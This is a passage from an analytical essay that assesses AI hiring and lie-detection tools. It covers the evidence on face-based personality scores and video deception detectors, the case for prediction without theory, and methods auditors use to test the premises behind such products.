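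Most other research uses a few public collections of video clips. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describe these collections.

| Collection | People | Clips | What the speakers lie about | Share of clips labelled as lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trials | 56 | 121 | Testimony in court | 50% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 35 | 325 | What an image shows | 50% |
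| MU3D | 80 | 320 | Whether they like someone | 50% |
| Box of Lies | 26 | 1,049 | Objects, in a talk-show game | 82% |
| DOLOS | 213 | 1,675 | Stories, in a comedy game show | 54% |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | Their profession, in a game show | 67% |

None of these datasets contains job interviews. The courtroom labels come from verdicts, so an honest defendant's testimony is labeled a lie if the jury convicts him. The last column matters because a program that labeled every clip in T4-Deception a lie would be right 67 percent of the time.

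Zhu and colleagues ran a competition in 2026 that tested whether lie detectors still work on unfamiliar material. Teams could train on the first four collections, using voice as well as video. Eighteen teams submitted results. The winner classified 71 percent of clips correctly, and the next two classified 58 and 57 percent correctly.

Those two figures overstate how well the second and third teams detected lies. Zhu and colleagues also reported each team's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of lies detected and runs from 0 to 100. The second team scored 7.7 and the third 11.3. The organisers' definitions imply that the lies the second team correctly identified made up less than 2 percent of all clips. A program that called every clip truthful would have been right at least 56 percent of the time, so the second team gained almost nothing over such a program. The winner had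 an F1 score of 64 but still misclassified more than one clip in four.

Huang and colleagues got a similar result with their own model, which writes a short report on the visual and vocal signs behind each verdict. Its accuracy averaged about 60 percent on datasets it had not trained on. They warn that small datasets make models more likely to learn shortcuts. A written report could help people notice a shortcut, but it could also make a guess seem well founded.

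Suen and colleagues' results suggest that video may contain some signs of deception, and no single experiment has ruled this out. But the claim that software can tell whether a stranger is lying, whatever the setting, is unsupported, and the poor results on unfamiliar clips are evidence against it. Even if the trustworthiness tool could detect lies in an interview, it might misjudge candidates, because someone who exaggerates in one interview may be perfectly honest at work.

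### From demonstrations to products

Most of these researchers tested models they had built themselves, so their results cannot show that a company's product works. Companies still sell such products. According to Andrews and colleagues, Faception markets one to defence contractors and claims it can predict "pedophilia", "terrorism" and "bingo playing". Even if Wu and Zhang's study had been flawless, it would not have tested any of these claims.

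Some systems have been tested more directly. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project, developed an avatar that questions travellers and scores their truthfulness from their faces and head movements. According to Suen and colleagues, its developers trained and tested it on 32 volunteers and reported that it recognised about 76 percent of honest people and 74 percent of deceptive ones. If it did equally well at a real border, it would wrongly suspect about a quarter of honest travellers. Travellers whose entry depends on the result also have much more to fear than volunteers in a trial, and fear may affect their faces whether or not they are lying.

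Manokara and colleagues tested a commercial product, Noldus's FaceReader, on the more basic task of detecting 25 movements of the face and head. A trained coder spent about 200 hours labelling 264 clips by hand, and the software's labels agreed acceptably with the coder's for only 10 of the 25 movements. Some of the disagreements may have been the coder's mistakes, since nobody else labelled the clips. But if software misses a movement or detects one that didn't happen, any emotion it infers from that error is doubtful, even where the theory about emotions is right.

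Sellers can be far more confident than researchers about how reliably software reads expressions. In Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, a representative of Zenus, which sells a camera system for reading people's reactions, says the system works with masks, without lighting, and outdoors "when people wear hats and sunglasses". The researchers in the automated-driving study had to exclude some participants because their software could not read expressions reliably, for reasons including ordinary glasses and looking down.

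## If a system predicts well, does it matter that its theory is false?

A false theory can still produce good predictions. Ancient astronomers who believed the Sun went round the Earth forecast eclipses quite well. An employer could defend face-reading software in the same way, arguing that if the scores forecast who will do well, it may not matter whether faces reveal character.

The best support for this defence comes from *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), in which four economists used software to infer the personalities of 96,000 MBA graduates from their photographs. The scores, called the "Photo Big 5", predicted school rank, pay, career advancement and job changes.

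### From photographs to careers

The Big Five are the traits in the most widely used model of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists usually measure them with a questionnaire. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) asked 12,447 volunteers to fill one in and upload photographs of themselves. They then trained separate neural networks for men and women to predict the questionnaire scores from the faces.

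Kachur and colleagues tested the networks on 1,245 volunteers whose photographs had not been used in training. The correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness, averaging 0.243. A model with the average correlation can correctly pick which of two random people has more of a trait 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its typical error in estimating someone's score is only about 3 percent smaller than the error from assuming that everyone is average. Kachur and colleagues concede that such a method "can hardly replace traditional personality measures".

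Guenzel and colleagues applied a later version of this model, trained on a larger sample, to the LinkedIn photographs of 70,593 men and 26,316 women who had completed full-time MBAs at 110 leading US schools between 2000 and 2023 and had taken a first job in the United States. In an earlier draft with detailed results (Guenzel and colleagues, 2025), they combined the five scores to rank people for each outcome, weighting each trait by how strongly it was associated with that outcome. They then compared the fifth of people whose personalities ranked as most "desirable" with the fifth ranked least desirable.

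| Outcome | Men, top fifth against bottom fifth | Women, top fifth against bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of business school, with controls | 2.6 places better | 6.6 places better |
| Pay in first job, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Pay in first job, with all controls | 4.3% higher | 4.7% higher |
| Growth in pay by the fifth year, with all controls | 2.2% more | 2.4% more |
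| Time with first employer, with all controls | 20% longer | 37% longer |

The full set of controls covers graduation year, race, age and school, and software estimates of the person's attractiveness and expression, how blurred the photo is and whether it has been edited. For comparison, with the same controls, Black men earned 3.5 percent less than white men, and Black women 7.3 percent less than white women. In a smaller sample from top schools, controlling for grades and test scores barely changed the link between the photo scores and pay.

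LinkedIn profiles do not show salaries, so Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, estimated the pay figures from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The pay gaps therefore show that people with different scores tend to get different jobs. They can't show which of two people with the same job and experience earns more. None of the outcomes directly measures how well anyone worked.

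The scores also predict very little about any one person. On their own, they accounted for 0.1 percent of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2 percent among women. If you picked two men at random, the one with the better score would have gone to the better school roughly 51 percent of the time. Guenzel and colleagues reply that school rank also explains little of the variation in careers, and employers use it anyway. This is a fair point because a small advantage can be worth having if an employer chooses among thousands of applicants and the photographs are free.

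However, they chose the weights using the same people they then compared, which exaggerates the gaps. The top fifth would do better than the bottom fifth even if the scores were random numbers. With tens of thousands of people, the effect on the gaps in first-job pay is slight. But for women's pay growth, no trait was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level once all the controls were included, so the 2.4 percent may be due to chance. Among 217 women at top schools, the gap in first-job pay was about 16 percent, again with no significant trait.

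Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate using the scores in hiring. Their position was less clear in the abstract of the 2025 draft, which called the scores "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes" before raising ethical concerns. The 2026 abstract drops that phrase. They describe reading personality from faces as "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", meaning that it judges people by the average for others who look like them. They note that an employer could adjust the software to select every race and sex equally, but would still have to ask whether it is right to reject some white men because of their faces. They think judging people this way would violate their autonomy and give them less reason to improve their personalities, since the improvement might never show.

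### Do the scores measure personality?

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* objected that none of the people in the photographs had taken a personality test. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where two of the economists teach, says the same. This is probably true of nearly all of them, but Guenzel and colleagues report in slides from a talk that they compared photo scores with survey measures of the traits for 544 men and 380 women, apparently students at top MBA programmes. The average correlation was 0.166 for men and 0.186 for women.

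These correlations are weaker than the ones Kachur and colleagues found and account for about 3 percent of the variation. Of every 100 people whose photo scores put them in the less conscientious half of the group, about 45 would be in the more conscientious half according to a survey. Surveys are imperfect too, since people's descriptions of themselves correlate only moderately (0.30 to 0.41) with their co-workers' descriptions of them. Even so, the photo scores agree with the surveys only about half as well as co-workers do.

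The correlations between the traits are another reason for doubt. If the photo scores measured the five traits separately, they should correlate with each other roughly as questionnaire scores do. Kachur and colleagues published these correlations for their volunteers, and Guenzel and colleagues for the graduates. The table shows some of them for men.

| Pair of traits | Volunteers' questionnaires | Volunteers' photo scores | MBA graduates' photo scores |
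|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.74 |

On the questionnaires, agreeable men tended to be conscientious. Among the graduates, men whose photos scored higher on agreeableness tended to score lower on conscientiousness, and the scores for conscientiousness, extraversion and openness rise and fall together as if they largely measured the same thing. The mismatch is smaller among women, and MBA graduates are an unusual group whose traits might really be related differently. But it seems more likely that the three scores reflect some of the same features of the pictures. Kachur and colleagues similarly suspected that differences in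 picture quality could explain why, in their own results, the predicted traits were more closely related than the measured ones.

Guenzel and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence on the other side. For 273 people, they compared scores from LinkedIn pictures with scores from student-directory pictures taken about eight years earlier, and the scores mostly agreed. This shows reliability, but the scores could also agree because they reflect bone structure, ethnicity or family background, which don't change in eight years either. They also point out that high conscientiousness scores go with better schools and high extraversion scores with worse ones, which matches survey findings on success in education. This is some support, but not all the results fit as well. Among women, high extraversion scores went with lower pay when Guenzel and colleagues controlled only for graduation year, and with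 higher pay when they used all the controls.

The study is therefore a case where prediction is real, though weak, and construct validity is doubtful.

### A forecast without a theory

An employer might accept all this and still want the scores, because it needs a forecast rather than an explanation to decide whom to interview.

This argument has a good deal of evidence behind it. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces it to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared statistical predictions with the judgement of experts. One of Meehl's examples came from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up a list of 21 facts about prisoners seeking parole in Illinois, such as their age, their offence and whether they had held a job. Burgess gave each man one point for every favourable fact and added up the points, which required no theory of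 crime. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

Burgess also compared his method's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. His predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. His predictions of a violation were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent. In a later review of 136 comparisons, mechanical methods were clearly better in 46 percent, experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent, and there was little difference in the rest.

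Recht explains why this happens with a short piece of decision theory. Suppose we judge a method by its average score over *N* people,

*S*avg = (1/*N*) Σ *S*(*p*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the prediction for person *i*, *y*ᵢ is what happened, and *S* gives points for accuracy. A method that has only the data *x* must make the same prediction for everyone with the same *x*. The best prediction for them depends only on how often the outcome occurs among such people, which is *P*(*y* | *x*). It makes no difference whether *x* measures personality, social class or something that nobody has a name for. If 60 percent of recruits with high photo scores stay for two years, and only 50 percent of those with low scores, an employer that wants people to stay will do better on average by hiring high scorers.

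Recht doesn't take this as a complete victory for statistics. He calls it "metrical determinism", because judging methods by their averages determines in advance which method will win. Meehl himself imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg, which anyone predicting this Friday would weigh above the average. The mathematics also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

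Still, the defence is strong. Insurers have priced risks from past rates for centuries, and a forecast can be useful even if nobody can explain it. The usual alternative to a photo score is a recruiter's impression rather than a well-tested theory of personality, and that impression may well depend on the applicant's face too. Critics of the defence have to show what is wrong with a prediction that works.

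### What a photograph can carry

Andrews and colleagues accept that models find real patterns in faces, but they do not accept that a model's accuracy shows what causes those patterns. They argue that the world is full of patterns and that researchers add more when they collect and label data.

They are less fair to Kachur and colleagues, whom they quote as finding "a potential biological basis" for the link between faces and personality. Kachur and colleagues used those words about a possible single factor behind all five traits, and immediately suggested picture quality as another explanation. They also said they could not attribute their results to face shape alone, because hairstyle, lighting and head angle may also carry signs of personality.

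In the MBA study, such visible things did account for much of the link with pay. Among men, the gap in first-job pay was 10.9 percent after allowing for graduation year and race, but 4.6 percent when Guenzel and colleagues also allowed for attractiveness, expression and other features of the picture. They report in their slides that clothes, make-up and haircuts have little or no effect on the results. However, they list no control for family background, and a graduate from a rich family might have better teeth, a better photographer and better contacts.

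Someone who cares only about prediction would not object to a link with class, because the forecast is still correct if graduates from rich families get better jobs. But the employer would be turning people away for having grown up with less money while believing it had assessed their personalities.

The score may also reflect employers' preferences. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 graduates have faces that employers like, and that half of the people in each group are good workers. Employers give well-paid jobs to 300 of the 500 with favoured faces (60 percent) and to 200 of the others (40 percent). Software that learns from pay will give higher scores to graduates with favoured faces, and its forecasts of pay will be right. Yet a company that hires by these scores gets no more good workers than before. Its hiring also adds to the pattern, so next year's data will seem to confirm the forecast.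 If favoured faces are equally common among women and men and in every ethnic group, a disparate-impact audit will find no disparity between those groups.

Nobody has shown that this explains the Photo Big 5 results. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but employers may also prefer faces that look competent or friendly. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers warn that relying on facial features in hiring could reinforce biases.

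An employer can partly avoid the problem by predicting good work instead of pay, if it has a measure of good work that doesn't depend on the same preferences. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat such choices as questions of validity and propose questions for developers to answer about whether the prediction task is legitimate.

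### When conditions change

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against relying on accurate forecasts in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. An employer who ranked applicants by careers predicted from their photographs would be doing this. Wang and colleagues examined eight such systems, and found at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in every case. They chose the eight from 47 real uses, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by two of them. They conclude that developers should have to justify these systems before anyone uses them, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

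One objection is that the people a model was trained on seldom resemble the people it scores. With the photo scores, for example, traits that were correlated among the volunteers were not correlated among the MBA graduates. Another objection is that people change their behaviour once a score matters. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of who will crash. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to richer neighbourhoods because the address improves the score, and teenagers who pass come to see themselves as safe drivers and take more risks.

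Job applicants would have an easier time than those families, because they would only need a new picture. Guenzel and colleagues say photo scores may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires, but they also think people might edit their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery if employers adopted the technology. They collected their data in 2023 and believe most people had not digitally altered their photos at that time.

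If faces and careers are connected through genes that affect both bones and temperament, the pattern could survive a change in how people take photographs. If they are connected because successful people pay for good portraits, the pattern will disappear when everyone can make a good portrait with software. A company that doesn't know which explanation is right can't tell in advance how long its forecasts will last. It can keep checking them, as a defender of pure prediction would recommend, but it may wait years to see how careers turn out.

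Wang and colleagues also argue that a good forecast may not lead to a good decision. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors had pointed out that some decisions need only a prediction. To decide whether to take an umbrella, you need to know whether it will rain, and your umbrella will not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem where one can choose the best action without studying causes. Hiring seems to support them. If a score predicts that some recruits will leave early, the employer could reject those people or improve the job, and the forecast doesn't show which would work better. But "best" is a high standard, and an employer with 5,000 applications and 50 interview places may be satisfied with a choice that is better than its present one.

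These objections apply even if the theory behind a tool is true. A sound test of conscientiousness could also go out of date, attract cheating or distract an employer from improving the job. The objections show that accurate forecasts are not enough to justify a system, but not that a false theory makes it worse.

### Which complaint survives

Suppose an employer tests the photo scores on its own applicants and finds that the scores predict who stays for two years. Creel and Hellman could no longer call the selection arbitrary, because it serves the employer's aims. Comparing the tool with a lottery would also be wrong.

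Even if a system's forecasts are right on average, a rejected applicant can object to a false judgment of her character. A report that she lacks conscientiousness may be wrong, and going by the survey evidence, such reports would be wrong nearly as often as right. The employer could answer her objection by not mentioning personality and telling her instead that people with photographs like hers have tended to leave early. Few employers would want to tell an applicant that, which suggests that the decision looks reasonable largely because it is described as a judgment of personality.

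The false label also encourages people to use the score where nobody has tested it. The MBA study covers LinkedIn photographs of business graduates and the jobs they got. A hospital might buy the same software to hire nurses, reasoning that conscientious nurses make fewer mistakes, or a manager might move an employee with a high extraversion score into sales. The only reason to expect the score to help with these decisions is that it measures the trait it is named after, which is the part of the claim with the weakest support. A false theory can therefore lead to bad decisions even if the original forecasts were good.

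Andrews and colleagues go further and say that acting on a model's output always means accepting a causal explanation. This is too strong, since people can pack an umbrella because the barometer has fallen without thinking that barometers cause rain. But the claim fits their example of a bank whose software recommends refusing loans to Black applicants. If the bank follows this advice, it treats the applicants as the source of the risk and ignores the possibility that its own past refusals and loan terms produced the pattern. An employer that calls a photo score "personality" similarly attributes a poor career to the applicant, when the cause may be how other employers reacted to her face.

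Other complaints about the photo scores do not depend on the theory being false. Even if faces did reveal conscientiousness, an applicant could object to losing a job because of a face she can't change, or to being shut out by every employer that uses the same software.

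## How can an auditor find out what a system assumes?

An auditor can only test a premise that someone has written down, and vendors seldom write theirs down. A company that sells a "conscientiousness" score states its conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Sloane and colleagues designed their matrix, a form with seven rows, to fill this gap. An auditor completes one for each tool.

| Element | What the auditor asks | How the auditor finds out |
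|---|---|---|
| Tool | What is its name? | Sales material |
| Hiring stage | At what stage does it operate? | Sales material |
| Goal | What is it for? | Sales material; interviews with developers and hiring managers |
| Data | What data go into training, testing and running it? | The same interviews; inspecting the data |
| Function | How does it work, and what does it optimise for? | The same interviews; inspecting the models and the product |
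| Assumption | Why is it useful, and how do an applicant's data relate to what the hiring manager wants? | The same interviews |
| Epistemological roots | Where do the assumptions come from, and what have critics said about that tradition? | Archives; the same interviews; observing developers and managers at work |

The possible hiring stages are finding candidates, screening them, interviewing them and making the final selection. Outsiders can fill in the matrix for a product already on sale, whereas developers usually write the other standard documents about a model. According to Sloane and colleagues, existing audits may cover a system's goal, data and function, but generally neglect its assumptions and roots.

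Meyer (2022), in *Hiring Algorithms Based on Junk Science May Cost You Your Dream Job*, reduces the task to asking what relationship the tool assumes between its input data and the purpose of its output, and whether research supports that assumption. Meyer's version is easier to use, but it leaves out the history.

### Four completed examples

Sloane and colleagues filled in the matrix for four products that employers use for screening.

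| | Hiretual | Codility | Pymetrics | Humantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: to assess | Experience | Skill | Ability | Personality |
| Data | Résumés, professional and social media profiles, the company's own database | Coding exercises | Game scores of applicants and workers | Résumé, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles |
| Function | Matches profiles to jobs | Screens by test results | Screens by game results | Matches personality profiles to jobs |
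| Assumption | Professional and social profiles can be matched to job fit | Coding tests predict job skills | Play predicts job success | Personality predicts job fit |
| Roots | Social network theory: your connections reveal who you are | Vocational aptitude testing: test scores predict ability | Eugenics: ability is innate and tests can reveal it | Personality types: personality is stable and predicts performance |

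A programmer who solves a Codility exercise has done a small piece of the job, so inferring that she can do the rest is a small step. Humantic has to infer someone's personality from her tweets, and then her success at work from her personality. The Humantic column covers only the second inference. It omits the assumption that software can tell a person's personality from a résumé or a Twitter profile, which distinguishes Humantic from an ordinary questionnaire. The pymetrics column similarly omits the assumption that a company's current employees are a good model for new ones.

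Sloane and colleagues worked from public information and historical research, and did not report interviewing any developers. This may explain the gaps in the assumption row, which their method relies on interviews to fill.

The entries are also too vague to refute. "Play predicts job success" would be true even if only one game was weakly connected to success in one job. To make the entries testable, an auditor has to go through the argument step by step, as Kane did with the algebra test, and state what result would count against each step.

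### Premises that evidence could refute

The first six rows are easy to fill in for the invented trustworthiness tool. It is a video-interview product used at the screening stage to turn away untrustworthy applicants before a manager meets them. Its data are webcam recordings and labellers' ratings of the people in the training videos. It uses facial movements to predict the rating a labeller would give, and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60. The assumptions are that faces show feelings, that feelings in an interview show character, and that character predicts conduct at work. These assumptions come partly from physiognomy, from the theory that liars reveal the emotions they try to hide, and from the idea in personality psychology that honesty is a lasting trait.

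The auditor then splits the assumption row into separate premises. The numbers below are invented, and the auditor and vendor would have to agree on real ones before either saw any results.

1. Applicants who say they feel uneasy narrow their eyes or smile late more often than applicants who say they feel calm.
2. People who feel uneasy in a recorded interview have more confirmed cases of dishonesty in earlier jobs than people who feel calm.
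3. Labellers who know nothing about the people in the training videos give lower ratings to those with a record of dishonesty than to others of the same age and sex.
4. At least nine in ten applicants who repeat the interview a month later score within 10 points of their first result.
5. Making honest applicants nervous, for instance by telling them how many rivals they have, lowers their scores by less than 5 points on average.
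6. Among people hired without regard to their scores, those who scored below 60 steal or falsify records at least twice as often as the rest.
7. The sixth premise holds in warehouses as well as in the offices where the vendor tested it.

The first premise would be false if a large study found that calm and uneasy applicants narrowed their eyes and smiled late equally often. No such finding could disprove "The face is a window on character", so that claim is less useful in an audit.

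Setting the cutoff also requires a judgement that evidence can inform but not settle. Suppose the sixth premise is true, and 4 percent of people who score below 60 later steal or falsify records, compared with 2 percent of the others. Of every 100 applicants the employer rejects, 96 would have done neither. The employer has to decide whether avoiding the other four justifies rejecting those 96.

### Does it matter where an idea came from?

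The most provocative entry in the four examples is "eugenics," listed for pymetrics. Sloane and colleagues add in a footnote that social scientists have thoroughly debunked the idea of innate, testable abilities, because these are socially constructed. A reader could easily take this as proof that pymetrics' games don't work.

That conclusion would commit the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, describes this as drawing a conclusion solely from a claim's origin, which may be irrelevant to whether the claim is true. Philosophers have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea from the reasons that justify it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) dates wide agreement on this distinction at least to a 1938 book by Hans Reichenbach.

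The auditor also has some choice over which ancestor to name. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces employment tests to Chinese civil service examinations held thousands of years ago. The belief that tests could reveal innate ability caught on in Western industry and universities in the early 1900s, and the US government's use of tests in the two world wars helped to spread them. An auditor could enter "civil service examinations" for pymetrics, or "eugenics" for Codility, and defend either. A tradition with an ugly past can also produce tests that partly work. Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that cognitive tests have some predictive validity, although they often put minority candidates at a disadvantage that the candidates' job performance does not justify.

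However, the history of a belief sometimes bears on its truth. Klement describes such cases in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, including arguments from the best explanation of why people hold the belief. The Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) similarly argues that the psychological origins of belief in God matter unless we have incontrovertible direct evidence for God.

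Probability theory shows how far this goes. When we learn that a tradition holds some claim, the odds that the claim is true change by this rule:

new odds = old odds × *P*(tradition holds the claim | claim is true) / *P*(tradition holds the claim | claim is false).

If physiognomists would have believed that faces reveal character whether or not they do, their belief is equally probable either way and doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. The long tradition behind the claim therefore doesn't support it, but it isn't evidence against it either. A vendor with a good study of its own can ignore the tradition.

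Pymetrics does not obviously need ability to be innate. Its model could pick out people who play like current employees just as well if those employees had learned their habits at school. But the eugenic idea points to an assumption that pymetrics does need, which is that the relevant differences between employees and other players exist before hiring and do not develop at work. If a year of trading made people play more boldly, the model would reject cautious applicants who would have become just as bold. An auditor could check this by having recruits play when they start and again a year later. An auditor who accepted "eugenics" as a verdict or dismissed it as an insult might never run this test.

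Roots are therefore most useful as leads. Sloane and Moss have since taken roughly this approach in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026). The study adapts the matrix to motion capture, which uses cameras and markers on the body to infer how a skeleton moves. Instead of the row for roots, it has auditors ask how people established the "ground truth" used to judge the system, and what assumptions that involves.

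*The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, 2024) examined the assumptions behind motion capture in a review of 278 works. The field's earliest data came from dismembering corpses or putting pins into the bones of living people. The later study by Harvey and colleagues reports that modern systems rest largely on data from a few thin male cadavers. They therefore tested whether a motion capture system's agreement with a tape measure depended on body size and sex. They measured 24 people with both methods, and 12 of them again about a month later. The gap between the two methods varied with shoulder width and height, but not detectably with sex. The sample is small, and Harvey and colleagues call the results exploratory.

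The method Harvey and colleagues used for comparison also had a disreputable past, because eugenicists had taken the same sort of body measurements. Harvey and colleagues recorded this history in the matrix and still used the tape measure, following current public health guides. They evidently did not think the method's history made its measurements wrong.

The two other known uses of the matrix are in papers Sloane also co-wrote, a 2022 study of personality software and a 2025 extension with Moss and Abigail Jacobs. No regulator or commercial auditor appears to have published a completed matrix. It also seems that no one has checked whether two auditors who fill it in separately for the same tool would list the same premises, a reliability test they would expect a personality questionnaire to pass.

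### What auditors can see

An auditor can start the first three rows of the matrix from sales material, but the other rows are much easier to complete from inside the company. Sloane and colleagues note that internal auditors may have access to the data, the models and the key employees, and can raise a problem before the product goes on sale. But their employer wants a good result, so they are badly placed to report that the product depends on a false idea. External auditors have more credibility and more freedom to question premises, but companies largely decide what they may see.

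Some arrangements combine the two. The computer scientists who audited pymetrics' code worked with the company, but the agreed scope left out validity. Bommasani and colleagues later got four years of the company's records under an agreement that prevented pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing their research. But the records they describe cover applications and recommendations, not later job performance.

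Auditors can learn a good deal from documents, even without the companies' cooperation. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) studied Humantic and its competitor Crystal. Both products score candidates on DiSC, a personality test that covers dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. According to DiSC's own website, the test is "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic reported accuracy of "80-100%" and Crystal 80 percent, but neither published its training data or explained its validation methods in any detail.

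Outsiders can also infer assumptions from what a product treats as interchangeable. Humantic and Crystal let employers rank one candidate's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if both sources give the same picture of a person. They also let employers compare scores from different months, which requires the same document to get the same score each time. Rhea and colleagues derived testable assumptions from these practices without seeing any code. Pymetrics reuses game results for 330 days and gives 12 of its games to applicants for every position. It must assume that how a person plays in January still describes her in November, and that the same games are informative about both warehouse workers and bankers.

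Simple trials can also expose a problem. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than human ones even though they lacked obvious information. Such trials show that something is wrong with the scores, but not what theory of a good candidate the developers had, if any.

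Auditors would have less work if vendors published their evidence. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic screening tests, including their reports and webinars. Fifteen mentioned bias, but 13 gave no information on validation. Of the other five, two only claimed to have validated their products, one gave some description of the validation, and pymetrics offered a small case study. Good&Co was the only one to publish several studies, and these covered its personality test, not the algorithm that used the results to recommend people for "culture fit".

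The count is out of date for at least one company, because HireVue, one of the 13, released a summary of Landers' review in 2021. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so it is unclear whether the industry as a whole has become more open. A company with no studies on its website may still have some and keep them confidential, as pymetrics did with some of its own.

Meyer argues that customers will not force vendors to publish. Employers learn how good a recruit is only after months or years, and a manager with too many applications welcomes any accepted way to shorten the pile. She has little reason to investigate the tool, since finding that it works would change nothing and finding that it doesn't would lose her the shortcut. This argument is probably too pessimistic about employers who lose a lot of money on bad hires and have the staff to study them, but it fits a company that hires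 hundreds of people into jobs they soon leave.

### When experts disagree

Even an auditor with full access may find that researchers disagree about one of the system's premises. Humantic rests partly on the idea that personality is stable. Sloane and colleagues report that psychologists commonly assume this but that disagreement is growing, and they cite a study of personality from age 14 to age 77.

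Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a hiring tool. People could change completely between school and retirement yet hardly change from one year to the next, and pymetrics needs only 330 days of stability. The auditor should ask how much stability the product requires and over what period. This question is narrower, and the two sides may well agree on the answer.

Rhea and colleagues avoided the dispute in another way, by testing only the assumptions built into the vendors' own products. They took no position on whether personality is a meaningful construct or predicts good work. If software finds a different personality when someone saves the same résumé in another file format, people who disagree about those questions can still agree that the software is at fault. They found both products substantially unstable. Passing such a test, however, would not show that personality is a meaningful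 construct or that it predicts good work.

Some of those questions are unavoidable, because selecting employees by personality only makes sense if personality predicts job performance. Rhea and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether it does. A 1965 review found it "difficult to advocate, with a clear conscience" using personality tests for most hiring decisions, and several later reviews agreed, but personnel departments kept using the tests. The Big Five model made them more respectable among psychologists in the 1990s, though some still consider their predictive validity disappointingly low.

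Sloane and colleagues want audit teams to include social scientists, psychologists and historians of science as well as lawyers and data scientists. Such a team would uncover more assumptions, but they do not explain what it should do if its psychologists disagree. Olteanu and colleagues ask only that people state the background knowledge they rely on, so that others can argue about it. They concede that this may not settle whether an assumption is baseless.

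An auditor can often also check whether the disagreement would change the decision. Suppose optimists put the correlation between a trait and job performance at 0.3, and pessimists put it at 0.1. If using the score would be reasonable even at 0.1, the employer need not wait for the experts to agree. If it would be reasonable only at 0.3, the auditor should report that the product depends on a disputed estimate and name the people who dispute it.

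Harvey and colleagues propose "symmetry" for cases where nobody knows which measurement is right. This idea from the sociology of science means examining rival claims by the same methods, as if either might be true. Their two ways of measuring shoulder width, a tape measure and a camera system, disagreed more for people with narrow shoulders. If the tape measure is right, the camera system may have a fault with narrow shoulders. If the camera system is right, the tape measure may be too sensitive to posture. Each possibility suggests a further experiment, though Harvey and colleagues accept that confirming a fault may still require a firmer ground truth.

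Treating the two methods symmetrically makes sense in motion capture because both measure a length that certainly exists. If a trustworthiness score disagreed with a careful record of thefts at work, the two should not get equal weight. The record may have gaps, but it is much better evidence of who stole.

### Qualities that depend on the setting

Listing premises and testing them presupposes that there is something definite to measure. Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023), in *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*, argue that for many qualities employers care about, there isn't. They identify four assumptions that hiring software shares with traditional psychological tests:

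- a person's quality is stable across times and settings
- it has a true value
- differences between measurements are errors
- a number can represent it meaningfully

These assumptions work well enough for lifting a given weight, where an applicant's results vary a little around some real level of strength. Teamwork and creativity are different, in their view, because what counts as good teamwork depends on the colleagues, the work and the culture. Someone may show it one way on a night shift and another in a design studio. On this account, the differences between settings are the information the employer wanted, and averaging removes them as if they were noise.

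Aizenberg and colleagues imagine an applicant, Paul, whose team kept going during the pandemic by covering for sick colleagues. In a conversation with the hiring manager, he can explain what this taught him, notice if the manager misunderstands, and try again. In an automated interview, software turns his words, voice and face into a teamwork score, and the manager may never hear the story. They conclude that algorithmic assessment is incompatible with qualities like teamwork, and that using it for them is scientifically and morally unacceptable. They also object that Paul loses the power to shape how others see him, which they regard as part of human dignity.

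Part of this argument is open to evidence. Suppose colleagues rate the same people's teamwork in several different teams. The ratings can be split up as

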